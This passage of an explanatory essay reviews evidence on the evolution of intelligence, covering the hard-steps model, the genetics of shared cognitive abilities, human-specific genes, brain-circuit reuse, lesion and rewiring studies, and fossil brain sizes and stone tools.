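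A second independent case would change the result greatly, because it would rule out extremely slow rates. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so its evolution can't be astronomically improbable. The abilities of crows and octopuses are similar evidence about the earlier stages of intelligence, but neither animal counts in the model as a second case of the human-level transition. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the calculation instead favours fast transitions.

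In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present atmospheric oxygen level, which the Earth has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of its history. Eukaryotes and animals also had to wait for oxygen, although they needed much less.

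Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Other cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own light-harvesting structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first group to succeed may also prevent others from following, by taking the available resources or changing the environment. Neanderthals may be an example, if modern humans drove them to extinction.

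Mills and colleagues present this as an alternative to Carter's argument and do not claim to have refuted it. Their account explains why humans could not have appeared in the first 90 per cent of Earth's history, but it leaves part of the coincidence unexplained. If oxygen built up for reasons unrelated to the Sun, it is still surprising that this took a large part of the Sun's lifetime. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of their model in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that the transition rates were so low that intelligence had a chance below one in 10^12 of evolving.

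The two explanations can be combined. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds waiting periods to Carter's model, during which the next step can't happen. If these add up to *D*, the average time of the last step becomes

(*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

The best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three if the habitable period is 5.7 billion years, humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through it, and the waits are 1.5 billion years. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes humans because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

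Telescope observations may eventually help decide between these views. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours should be extremely rare, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on old enough Earth-like planets. Astronomers would have to rule out non-living sources of oxygen, for example by also looking for methane. But finding many oxygen-rich planets would not show how often ape-like animals evolve the intelligence to invent algebra.

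## What human genetics shows about shared causes of mental abilities

The animal studies of *g* usually involved a few dozen animals. Geneticists have test scores and DNA from several hundred thousand people, so they can look for the causes of the correlations between mental abilities. If the DNA variants that help people with arithmetic also help them with memory and vocabulary, the three abilities share causes. A shared cause could be a single general mechanism, but it could also be something as unspecific as healthy blood vessels.

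### Twins and generalist genes

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If the reading scores of identical twins correlate at 0.8 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5, geneticists double the difference and conclude that genetic differences account for 60 per cent of the variation in reading. (This assumes that parents and schools don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect reading.)

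To compare two abilities, researchers correlate one twin's reading with the other twin's mathematics. Suppose this gives 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, and both abilities have a heritability of 0.6. The genetic correlation is then

2 × (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.67

A genetic correlation of 1 means that the genetic influences on two abilities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation can be high even if genes have little influence on either ability.

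Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas proposed in 2005 that largely the same genes affect different abilities, and called them generalist genes. *Reading and Generalist Genes* gives an average genetic correlation of about 0.70 between reading, language and mathematics, and about 0.60 between these and other abilities such as vocabulary and spatial reasoning. It interprets 0.70 as roughly a 70 per cent chance that a gene found to affect one ability will also affect another. This interpretation is loose, because the same figure could arise if every variant affected both abilities in somewhat different proportions.

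The twin method can't identify which genes are involved, so *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* left the proof to DNA studies. It predicted that most, but not all, of the genes those studies found for reading would also affect mathematics, and that most of those genes would also affect memory and spatial ability.

### Shared variants in DNA studies

In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers examine millions of places where people's DNA differs by a single letter, and check whether people with one letter score slightly higher on average than people with the other. About a million of these comparisons are independent, so the usual one-in-twenty standard for a chance result would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore count a variant only if chance would produce a link that strong less than once in 20 million comparisons. They can also estimate genetic correlations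 from unrelated people, by checking whether variants that go with higher scores on one test tend to go with higher scores on another. This method uses variants from across the genome, including the many that are too weak to meet the GWAS standard individually.

The main test of the generalist genes hypothesis by this method is *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021). It used seven short tests from UK Biobank, a medical research project with half a million British volunteers. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each test. All the genetic correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.53. Ordinary correlations between the scores averaged only 0.23, partly because random errors in short tests lower ordinary correlations but not genetic ones. A single general factor accounted for 58 per cent of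 the genetic variance on average, but the share varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Task | Genetic variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Trail making | Touch numbers and letters alternately, in order | 95% |
| Tower rearranging | Work out how many moves turn one stack of hoops into another | 73% |
| Symbol-digit | Match numbers to symbols against the clock | 69% |
| Matrices | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 68% |
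| Verbal-numerical reasoning | Answer up to 13 word and number problems in two minutes | 51% |
| Pairs memory | Remember where matching cards are | 42% |
| Reaction time | Press a button when two cards match | 9% |

De la Fuente and colleagues linked 30 places in the genome to the general factor. They also found 24 places, including three of those 30, that affected the tests in a pattern the factor couldn't explain. In a separate Scottish study, 6,950 people took four other tests, and the average genetic correlation among those tests was 0.52. All the participants had European ancestry, so the figures may not hold for people of other ancestries.

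In genetics, as in the animal studies, a general factor depends on which tests go into it. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language to the seven. The general factor then accounted for 47 per cent of the genetic variance overall. For verbal-numerical reasoning, the proportion rose from 51 to 85 per cent, while for trail making it fell from 95 to about 71 per cent. They cite work in which general factors from different sets of tests correlated at 0.99, so the choice of tests may matter less when the sets are diverse enough.

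The twelve tests also formed clusters. Genetic correlations averaged 0.84 among the language tests and 0.59 among the Biobank tests, but only 0.32 between the two groups. Age may explain part of the gap, because the language tests came from people aged 5 to 26 and the Biobank tests from people over 40.

When Procopio and colleagues removed the general factor, the average genetic correlation between the tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07. An average near zero is roughly what we should expect after removing what the tests have in common, so the individual pairs are more informative. Trail making and symbol-digit still had a genetic correlation of 0.66, while the correlation between trail making and verbal-numerical reasoning fell from 0.75 to −0.62. One factor is therefore too simple to describe how the tests share genetic causes.

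*Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) instead grouped the tests into three abilities: reaction speed, reasoning about new problems, and acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Reaction speed had a genetic correlation of 0.28 with reasoning and 0.15 with knowledge, and reasoning and knowledge correlated at 0.49. Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia tended to go with slower reactions and weaker reasoning, but with slightly more knowledge after the researchers removed the part that knowledge shares with speed and reasoning. This pattern would be surprising if all three abilities depended on only one mechanism.

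Only one place in the genome was individually significant for both reasoning and knowledge. The correlation of 0.49 is a better measure of their genetic overlap, because each GWAS detects only the strongest variants, and two studies can easily detect different ones.

The DNA studies support a moderate version of the generalist genes hypothesis. Different abilities share many genetic influences, though probably fewer than the early twin studies suggested, and each ability also has many of its own.

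### Thousands of small effects

*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest GWAS of intelligence so far, which covers 490,700 people and found 620 separate common variants. It relied mostly on the Biobank's verbal-numerical reasoning test, so by itself it provides little evidence about whether different abilities share genetic causes. The researchers had real scores for 283,418 of the Biobank's participants and predicted the rest from 82 other facts about each person. The predictions correlated at 0.46 with real scores, while the same person's scores on two attempts at the test correlate at about 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that the predictions probably also reflect some influences that have little to do with intelligence, such as social background.

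A common variant typically changes scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, equivalent to 1.5 points on an IQ scale. Together, common variants account for about 16 per cent of the variation in this study, whereas twin studies estimate that genetic differences account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence. Part of the gap comes from rare variants and noise in a two-minute test, and part may come from overestimates in twin studies.

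Rare variants that damage a gene can have much larger effects. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which such variants were associated with lower scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation (4 to 15 IQ points). Fourteen of these genes were already known causes of developmental disorders.

A link between a variant and a score doesn't prove that the variant affects the carrier's score. Parents who carry the variant may keep more books at home, or it may be more common in a region with better schools. Genetic correlations are particularly vulnerable to another problem, which is that people tend to choose partners who resemble them. If good readers often have children with good mathematicians, the children inherit variants for both abilities. Reading and mathematics will then be genetically correlated even if no variant affects both.

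Families offer a way around this, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. In *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*, the effects within families correlated at only 0.49 with those from an ordinary GWAS of cognitive ability, which suggests that the ordinary estimates are substantially distorted. Van den Berg and colleagues, with 9,939 sets of two parents and a child, found a correlation that did not differ significantly from 1. They also found signs that earlier results were biased because the people who took the test were better educated than those who didn't. But family samples of this size are small for such tiny effects. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* examined 34 traits and found that factors other than direct genetic effects contributed substantially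 to the GWAS results for 27 of them. The genetic correlations between abilities are therefore less secure than the enormous samples suggest, and the best check would be to estimate them from effects within families alone.

### From shared variants to shared machinery

Even a variant that really does affect two abilities can do so in several ways, all of which produce a genetic correlation.

A genetic variant that affects two mental abilities may act on one mechanism that both use. For example, a variant that helps people keep several things in mind should improve both their mental arithmetic and their performance on visual pattern tasks.

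It may instead act on many separate mechanisms at once. Several of van den Berg's 26 genes, such as *CACNA1A* and *KCNMA1*, contain instructions for channels that let charged particles into or out of neurons. Like the speed of nerve fibres, these channels affect even circuits that have nothing else in common. A variant in *APOE*, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, is a similar reason for caution. De la Fuente and colleagues found that it was related to most of the tests in proportion to how much they depended on the general factor. The exception was verbal-numerical reasoning, which hardly declines with age in this group. The variant apparently affects how brains age, and ageing impairs many abilities.

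A genetic variant may instead affect one ability, which then improves another. Londono-Correa and colleagues found only one region of the genome associated with both reasoning and knowledge. It had no detectable link to the part of knowledge that is independent of speed and reasoning. They suggest that the region affects knowledge only through reasoning, because people who reason well learn more. But the region contains 58 genes, and people inherit nearby variants together, so one gene could also affect reasoning while a neighbouring gene affects knowledge.

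Pleiotropy, the influence of one genetic variant on several traits, is thus much easier to establish than a shared mechanism. De la Fuente and colleagues write that their discoveries are "insufficient for determining the causes of the positive manifold".

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise from many independent elements. Suppose the mind has 1,000 such elements, which he later called bonds, and each test draws on a random 300 of them. Any two tests then share about 90 bonds, and if each bond contributes equally, their scores correlate at 90/300, or 0.3, which is also the average correlation that Procopio and colleagues give for human mental tests. All the tests correlate positively and a general factor appears, even though each bond is involved in only a fraction of the tests.

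Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other develop. A child who reads well can learn mathematics from a book, and a child who reasons well can guess the meaning of new words. In a simple version with two abilities, the levels a child ends up with are

reading = *R* + 0.2 × mathematics

mathematics = *M* + 0.2 × reading

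where *R* and *M* are the levels that each ability would reach without the other's help. Four children are enough to show the effect.

| *R* | *M* | Final reading | Final mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| 96 | 48 | 110 | 70 |
| 48 | 96 | 70 | 110 |
| 96 | 96 | 120 | 120 |

The starting values *R* and *M* are uncorrelated, but the final scores correlate at 0.38. The second child is better at mathematics than the first only because she reads better. If a genetic variant caused her higher *R*, a large enough GWAS would detect its association with both abilities.

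Recent results on children partly fit mutualism. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* (2026) describes a study of 6,495 British children with IQ scores at ages 4, 8 and 16. The link between common variants and IQ grew stronger as the children got older. Mutualism predicts this, because early advantages would spread from one ability to another, but the link could also grow because older children have more freedom to choose their own books and friends. The link between rare, damaging variants and IQ weakened over the same years, which mutualism doesn't obviously predict.

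Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to the idea of a common mechanism. They propose that each test requires some specialised processes, such as those for words or shapes, and some executive ones, such as focusing attention or suppressing a wrong answer. Many tests use the same executive processes, and strength in other processes can't make up for a failure in one of them. If someone loses track of a problem half the time, they will solve at most half of such problems, however large their vocabulary is. The theory predicts that tests with heavy executive demands should depend most on the general factor, which fits the figures of 95 per cent for trail making and 9 per cent for reaction time. But these figures would also fit a single general ability, if trail making needs more of it than reaction time does.

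The DNA data are some evidence against the first two theories, which predict uneven effects. In the example with the four children, raising *R* improves reading by 50 points and mathematics by only 10. In de la Fuente's study, 27 of the 30 variants linked to the general factor passed a check for such unevenness. However, a variant failed only if its pattern would arise by chance less than once in 20 million times, so moderately uneven effects would have passed. A variant could also influence many of Thomson's bonds at once, which would even out its effects.

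These theories matter for the compact hypothesis because each one explains the human *g* factor without assuming a single method behind it. Process overlap theory comes closest to describing a compact mind, since it proposes a small number of processes that work across many domains, rather like Koenigshofer's mechanisms for similarity and causality.

### The design that everyone shares

Twin studies and GWAS have a more basic limitation, which larger samples won't remove. They explain differences between people, but most of what makes humans good at learning is probably the same in nearly everyone. Genes determine that people grow five fingers on each hand, yet finger number has low heritability, because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. A learning mechanism that worked equally well in everyone would have no heritability.

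In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make the related point that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any individual is. They propose measuring an individual's generality by how consistently it solves tasks up to a given level of difficulty. In their example, two agents each solve 62.5 per cent of the same set of problems. One solves the easy problems in every subject and fails the hard ones. The other has mixed results at every level of difficulty and always fails in one subject. The first is more general despite the equal totals, and we can see this without comparing either agent with a wider population.

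Yudkowsky argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that nearly everyone must have the parts of any complex evolved mechanism, because a gene variant that depends on another is unlikely to spread until the other is common. If a mechanism needed six genes and each were present in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six. He concludes that the differences between people are small adjustments to machinery they all have, and that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as anyone else.

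A commenter on the essay objected that a new gene can still spread, though more slowly, if only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on. Selection can also keep several variants of a gene in the population, for instance when each is useful only while rare. These objections weaken the argument as it applies to pairs of genes, but only slightly as it applies to machinery with dozens of parts.

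If Yudkowsky is right, the 620 common variants are mostly small adjustments to a learning system whose basic plan a GWAS can't detect. Damaging variants reveal a little of that plan by showing which parts the system needs. Damage to any of van den Berg's 26 genes lowered scores, but knowing that a gene is needed doesn't explain how the system works.

### Genes that only humans have

Geneticists can get around this limitation by comparing humans with other apes. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ in millions of places, and a few of these differences are genes that exist only in humans. Researchers can add these genes to the brains of other animals.

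*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that it increased the number of certain precursor cells in the brains of mouse embryos, and that some of these normally smooth brains began to fold. In a later experiment, marmoset foetuses with the gene grew a larger and more folded neocortex. Two teams described another small family of genes, *NOTCH2NL*, in 2018. These genes keep precursor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains most of these genes tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy tend to have large ones, though other genes in the same stretch may contribute.

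Another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, makes the connections between neurons mature more slowly and increases the number of connections. Some human-specific changes affect regulatory DNA instead of genes. When researchers gave mice the human version of a regulatory region called HARE5, precursor cells divided faster and the embryos' brains grew about 12 per cent larger than in mice with the chimpanzee version.

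All four examples affect growth or wiring over large parts of the cortex, and none is known to build a circuit for a particular skill. They resemble the longer schedule of brain growth that Finlay and Darlington described. There is a little evidence that such growth improves learning. Mice with *ARHGAP11B* did better on a test of flexible memory, and mice with *SRGAP2C* learned a sensory task better.

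*FOXP2* is the best-known candidate for a gene that affects one particular skill. About half the members of a British family known as KE inherited a damaged copy and have severe difficulty with speech and grammar. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in only two of roughly 700 amino acids. Yet mice with the human version formed the habit of following a maze route more quickly, so the change may affect how animals learn sequences of movements in general. Londono-Correa and colleagues linked nine places in the genome to knowledge independent of speed and reasoning. One of them is near *FOXP2*, and earlier studies had linked variants there to body weight and willingness to take risks.

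The experiments are better at finding genes for general brain growth than genes for specific mental abilities. Researchers can count precursor cells in a dish or weigh a mouse embryo's brain, but neither measurement will reveal a gene that improves grammar or reasoning about other people's beliefs.

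## Whether the human brain uses the same circuits for many tasks

No gene can have evolved for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring note in *The reading brain* (2026) that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Yet readers of every script have a patch of cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds especially strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere in all of them. Hannagan (2015) describes a similar area for digits. Natural selection did not make either area for its present job, so learning must have adapted older circuits.

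### How people read with visual cortex

Stanislas Dehaene calls this process neuronal recycling. In 2007 he and Laurent Cohen proposed that a cultural skill has to settle in circuits that are "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" (quoted in *A cultural side effect*). Readers have to recognise small combinations of lines at any size or position. The visual cortex already did this for objects before writing existed, because corners and T-junctions help to identify a pot from any distance. People have also adapted writing to suit the visual cortex. Mark Changizi and colleagues found in 2006 that the line junctions common in the world's scripts are also common in natural scenes.

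Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, used functional MRI to scan 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The faster people read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to strings of letters, and reading speed accounted for 46.5 per cent of the variation in that response. The link also held among people who had never gone to school, so reading itself, rather than schooling, probably caused the change. In people who could not read, the same area responded to faces, tools and checkerboards.

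If reading takes over older circuits, their original functions might suffer. Dehaene and colleagues found that the word area responded slightly less to faces in readers than in illiterate people from similar social backgrounds, but the spots that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, found no such loss in another group with widely varying literacy. Reading made the brain's responses to text and faces more similar without shrinking the area that responded to other things.

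*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which five-year-olds who could not yet read had 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. Before the lessons, the future word area responded about equally to words, faces and cars. Afterwards the two groups differed, mostly because the response to words had fallen in the spoken-language group. If words and faces competed for space, the children whose response to words rose most should have lost the most response to faces. Among the children who studied letters, however, the two changes were positively correlated (+0.48). Two weeks was too short to produce a clear preference for words, so competition could still appear later.

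### Reuse across the whole brain

Anderson argues in *Neural reuse* (2010) that evolution and learning constantly reuse circuits. He surveyed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments from eleven fields, including vision, language, mathematics and emotion, and found that a typical region of cortex was active in nine of the eleven fields. He distinguishes a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from its many "uses". In his view, different skills depend on overlapping sets of regions combined in different patterns.

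Anderson found that language, which evolved recently, used more widely scattered brain regions than any other domain he compared, while vision, action and attention were among the least scattered. If any patch of cortex could easily learn any operation, a new skill like language would be best placed in a few neighbouring patches, because long nerve fibres use material and energy. Anderson concludes that each circuit performs a relatively fixed operation, so the brain has to assemble a new skill from circuits that already perform the right operations, wherever they are. This is close to Hanson's toolbox, and it counts against the idea that any part of the cortex can learn anything.

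The figure of nine fields out of eleven probably exaggerates how general the regions are. If one positive result is enough to count, then with about 134 experiments per field, a region that appears by mistake in 2 per cent of experiments has a 93 per cent chance of being counted in any given field. The survey also pools results from different people, whose brains don't line up exactly, so two neighbouring specialised regions can look like one general region. Anderson got the same pattern when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions, but using smaller regions doesn't make different people's brains line up.

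Anderson cites Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, as a language region that is also active when people prepare, recognise and imitate actions. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) analysed each person's brain separately and found one set of patches that responded quite specifically to language, surrounded by another that responded to many kinds of task.

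### The multiple-demand network

Those general patches belong to what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active when almost any task gets harder. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, again examined each person separately. The same small areas were active when a person did arithmetic, held information in working memory or ignored a distraction. In *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2023), one frontal region responded to a heavier memory load whether people were remembering letters, faces, scenes or words. A neighbouring language region barely responded to a heavier load, even when people were remembering words.

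*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests that the network might select the right operations for each step of a task and put them together, as any complicated task requires. People with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, make more errors as the number of rules grows. Extra rules can increase errors even when people know that those rules don't currently apply. A network that chooses and combines operations would give Hanson's toolbox the search procedure it needs, and would resemble the executive processes in process overlap theory.

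Two tasks that activate the same region on a brain scan could still use different neurons, because the smallest unit of a scan contains hundreds of thousands of them. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) found that patterns of activity in these regions represented rules about sounds differently from rules about sights. The network takes part in both kinds of task but apparently doesn't use one abstract code for both.

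### What brain damage does to reasoning

A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studies of brain damage are better evidence of what the region contributes. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) tested 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. Damage to the multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage elsewhere did not.

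A larger study had conflicting results. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people twelve puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Only patients with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected scores.

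This result is weaker evidence against the network than the size of the study suggests. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured "extent" as the share of a patient's damage that fell inside the network, so a tiny injury entirely inside it scores 100 per cent, while a large injury that destroys far more of the network might score 30. Both studies found that damage to some parts of the cortex impairs reasoning about new problems much more than damage to others, but their results differ on whether the parietal part of the network is essential.

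Fluid intelligence is also not all people need to cope with an unfamiliar situation. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients who did well on standard tests but badly at everyday tasks such as a series of shopping errands. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier findings that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor results on several classical tests of frontal-lobe function, but not on a more lifelike task.

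### Faces and language

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but still recognise most objects. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man with the opposite problem. After a head injury he had great difficulty recognising objects and reading, yet he recognised faces normally. His case is evidence against the idea that faces are just harder to recognise, so that slight damage to a general recognition system affects them first. Anderson objects that such pairs of cases don't prove that the brain has separate modules, and that many famous patients had several problems at once. The cases still make it very unlikely that one undivided circuit recognises both faces and objects.

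The separation of language from reasoning matters more for the argument from evolution. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review evidence that the brain's language network responds to words and sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic or computer code. Some patients with severe damage to this network can barely speak or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out causes. So people probably don't use spare capacity in their language circuits for algebra, although Darwin hoped to draw that conclusion from Chauncey Wright's remark about language and brain power. These patients had language when they learned arithmetic and chess, though, so their cases don't show that anyone could learn such skills without it.

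Brain damage can remove a single ability even when evolution didn't design a circuit for it. Damage to the word area can leave people unable to read even though they can still speak, recognise objects and write. They often can't read what they have just written. Nobody inherits a reading circuit, so the loss of one ability doesn't show whether a specialised circuit came from the genes or from practice.

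### One circuit repeated?

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of neurons that runs through all the cortical layers. On this view, whether a patch of cortex handles vision or touch depends only on what it is connected to. Byrnes's claim that the cortex runs a single learning algorithm derives from this proposal.

To test whether auditory cortex could process visual input, Mriganka Sur and colleagues made nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets grow into the relay that normally carries signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. In the grown ferrets, neurons in this cortex responded to lines at particular angles and formed an orderly map of those angles, much like the one in normal visual cortex. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still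 detect lights after the researchers destroyed the usual visual pathway on the rewired side, but mostly failed after the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, set a strict standard for saying that a patch of cortex has taken on a new function. The patch must receive a new kind of input and perform a computation it doesn't normally perform, and the animal must use the result. They think even the ferret experiment falls short of this standard. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the experiment did not show that the animals used the new map. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* also reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets respond to sights. Since auditory and visual cortex are already built alike, Makin and Krakauer ask whether the experiment would have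 worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex.

This is a good argument against the view that the cortex starts out blank, but it also supports part of Mountcastle's view. Sur's group suggested that the main sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" on any input, and Makin and Krakauer accept that explanation. If auditory cortex can process visual input because it already does much the same thing as visual cortex, then at least those two areas share a basic circuit.

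Other regions differ more. The motor cortex has no distinct fourth layer, while that layer is unusually thick in the primary visual cortex of primates. In monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex have many times more connections than similar neurons in the primary visual cortex. Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues (2018) sorted neurons from two distant areas of mouse cortex by which genes were active in each cell. The areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one area. Genes set up many such differences before the animal has much experience, though brain activity then modifies them.

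Someone who believes in a uniform algorithm can answer that these regional differences are adjustments to one design. For instance, two columns could change their connections by the same rule while activity fades more slowly in one, which would make that column better at holding information. This may be right, but it is hard to test until its defenders say which differences would count against it.

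### Visual cortex without sight

Experiments on deaf cats suggest that a brain region can keep its function when its input changes. Researchers cooled a part of the auditory cortex that normally helps cats locate sounds, temporarily switching it off in one hemisphere. Hearing cats then had trouble turning towards sounds on the opposite side, but still turned towards lights. Cats that had been deaf from soon after birth almost completely stopped turning towards lights on that side, so the region was now helping them locate things by sight. When researchers cooled a visual area instead, both groups failed to turn towards lights, so the auditory region had not replaced the visual system.

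Many areas of visual cortex in blind people follow the same pattern. An area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to hands they explore by touch. Sounds of different kinds of object also produce a pattern of responses in blind people similar to the one that pictures produce in sighted people. Sighted people have weaker versions of some of these responses. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains reorganizes the sighted brain* (2025) found that activity in part of sighted participants' visual cortex rose within a week of starting to learn Braille, including when they read by touch. New long-distance nerve fibres are unlikely to grow that quickly, so learning probably strengthened existing connections.

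Language is harder to explain in this way. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to speech and to mathematical problems. The response is stronger for meaningful words, sentences with more complex grammar and harder sums. People with a stronger response also tend to understand complicated sentences better. These effects are often weaker in people who lost their sight as adults, which suggests that early development matters. Xiao and colleagues consider Makin and Krakauer's standard for reorganisation reasonable, but doubt that amplifying existing signals could produce responses so sensitive to grammar and difficulty.

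The evidence that blind people need this activity is disputed. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made in reading Braille. But these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did, which is odd if the visual cortex had only taken on some of the processing of touch. Repeated pulses also affect regions beyond the one under the coil. Children who gain sight through cataract surgery, some as late as age twelve, immediately see something and even experience certain visual illusions, so their visual cortex evidently remained usable for vision. Xiao and colleagues also report that connections within the visual cortex of blind people still largely follow the layout of the visual field.

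### Telling a shared rule from a shared circuit

Brain damage is the most direct test of whether tasks share a circuit, because it should impair every task that uses the damaged tissue. The lesion studies support a partly shared circuit for solving unfamiliar problems, while face blindness and the loss of language in people who can still do arithmetic rule out a single circuit for everything. These findings are only weak evidence about whether the circuits learn in the same way, because circuits built by a single learning rule would still fail separately if they were damaged.

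Rewiring experiments test whether brain areas learn by the same rule. The ferrets' auditory cortex formed a map of angles when it received signals from the eyes, which is good evidence that two sensory areas organise their input by similar rules. It doesn't show that a ferret sees and hears with one circuit. In humans, the word area shows that a general ability to learn can produce a specialised circuit, since it must have formed that way. But it formed in tissue that was already good at recognising shapes, so it doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex could have learned the same job.

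A shared learning rule might also explain less about human intelligence than Byrnes's argument requires. Neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their connections in rats as well as in people, and all mammals have a cortex. If people learn algebra with the same rule that rats use to learn a maze, the difference in their intelligence must come from something else, such as the number of neurons, how they are connected or what people learn from one another.

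## Fossils, tools and the contribution of culture

Fossil skulls preserve the size of a brain but not its wiring, and stone tools preserve a small part of what their makers had learned. By dating both, researchers can check whether human abilities grew along with the brain or only later, as people learned more from one another.

### Seven million years of brains and tools

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average brain volumes for human ancestors and their extinct relatives. For comparison, chimpanzee brains average 405 millilitres. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the tools of these ancestors and relatives.

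| Years ago | Typical brain volume | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 360–370 ml (one skull) | None found |
| 3.3 million | About 450 ml | First known flaked stones, in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | 450–510 ml | Sharp flakes struck from a hand-held stone (Oldowan tools) |
| 1.8 million | About 825 ml | Hand-axes flaked on both sides (Acheulean tools) |
| 600,000 | About 1,230 ml | More elaborate hand-axes, and later wooden spears and stone blades with handles |
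| 230,000 | About 1,500 ml | Flakes of a planned shape, struck from a specially prepared stone |
| Today | About 1,330 ml | |

The oldest fossil that Tattersall and colleagues accept as *Homo sapiens* is about 230,000 years old, but other researchers also count skulls from Morocco that are about 300,000 years old. Farming began only 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. Our species therefore lived without farming for about 95 per cent of its history.

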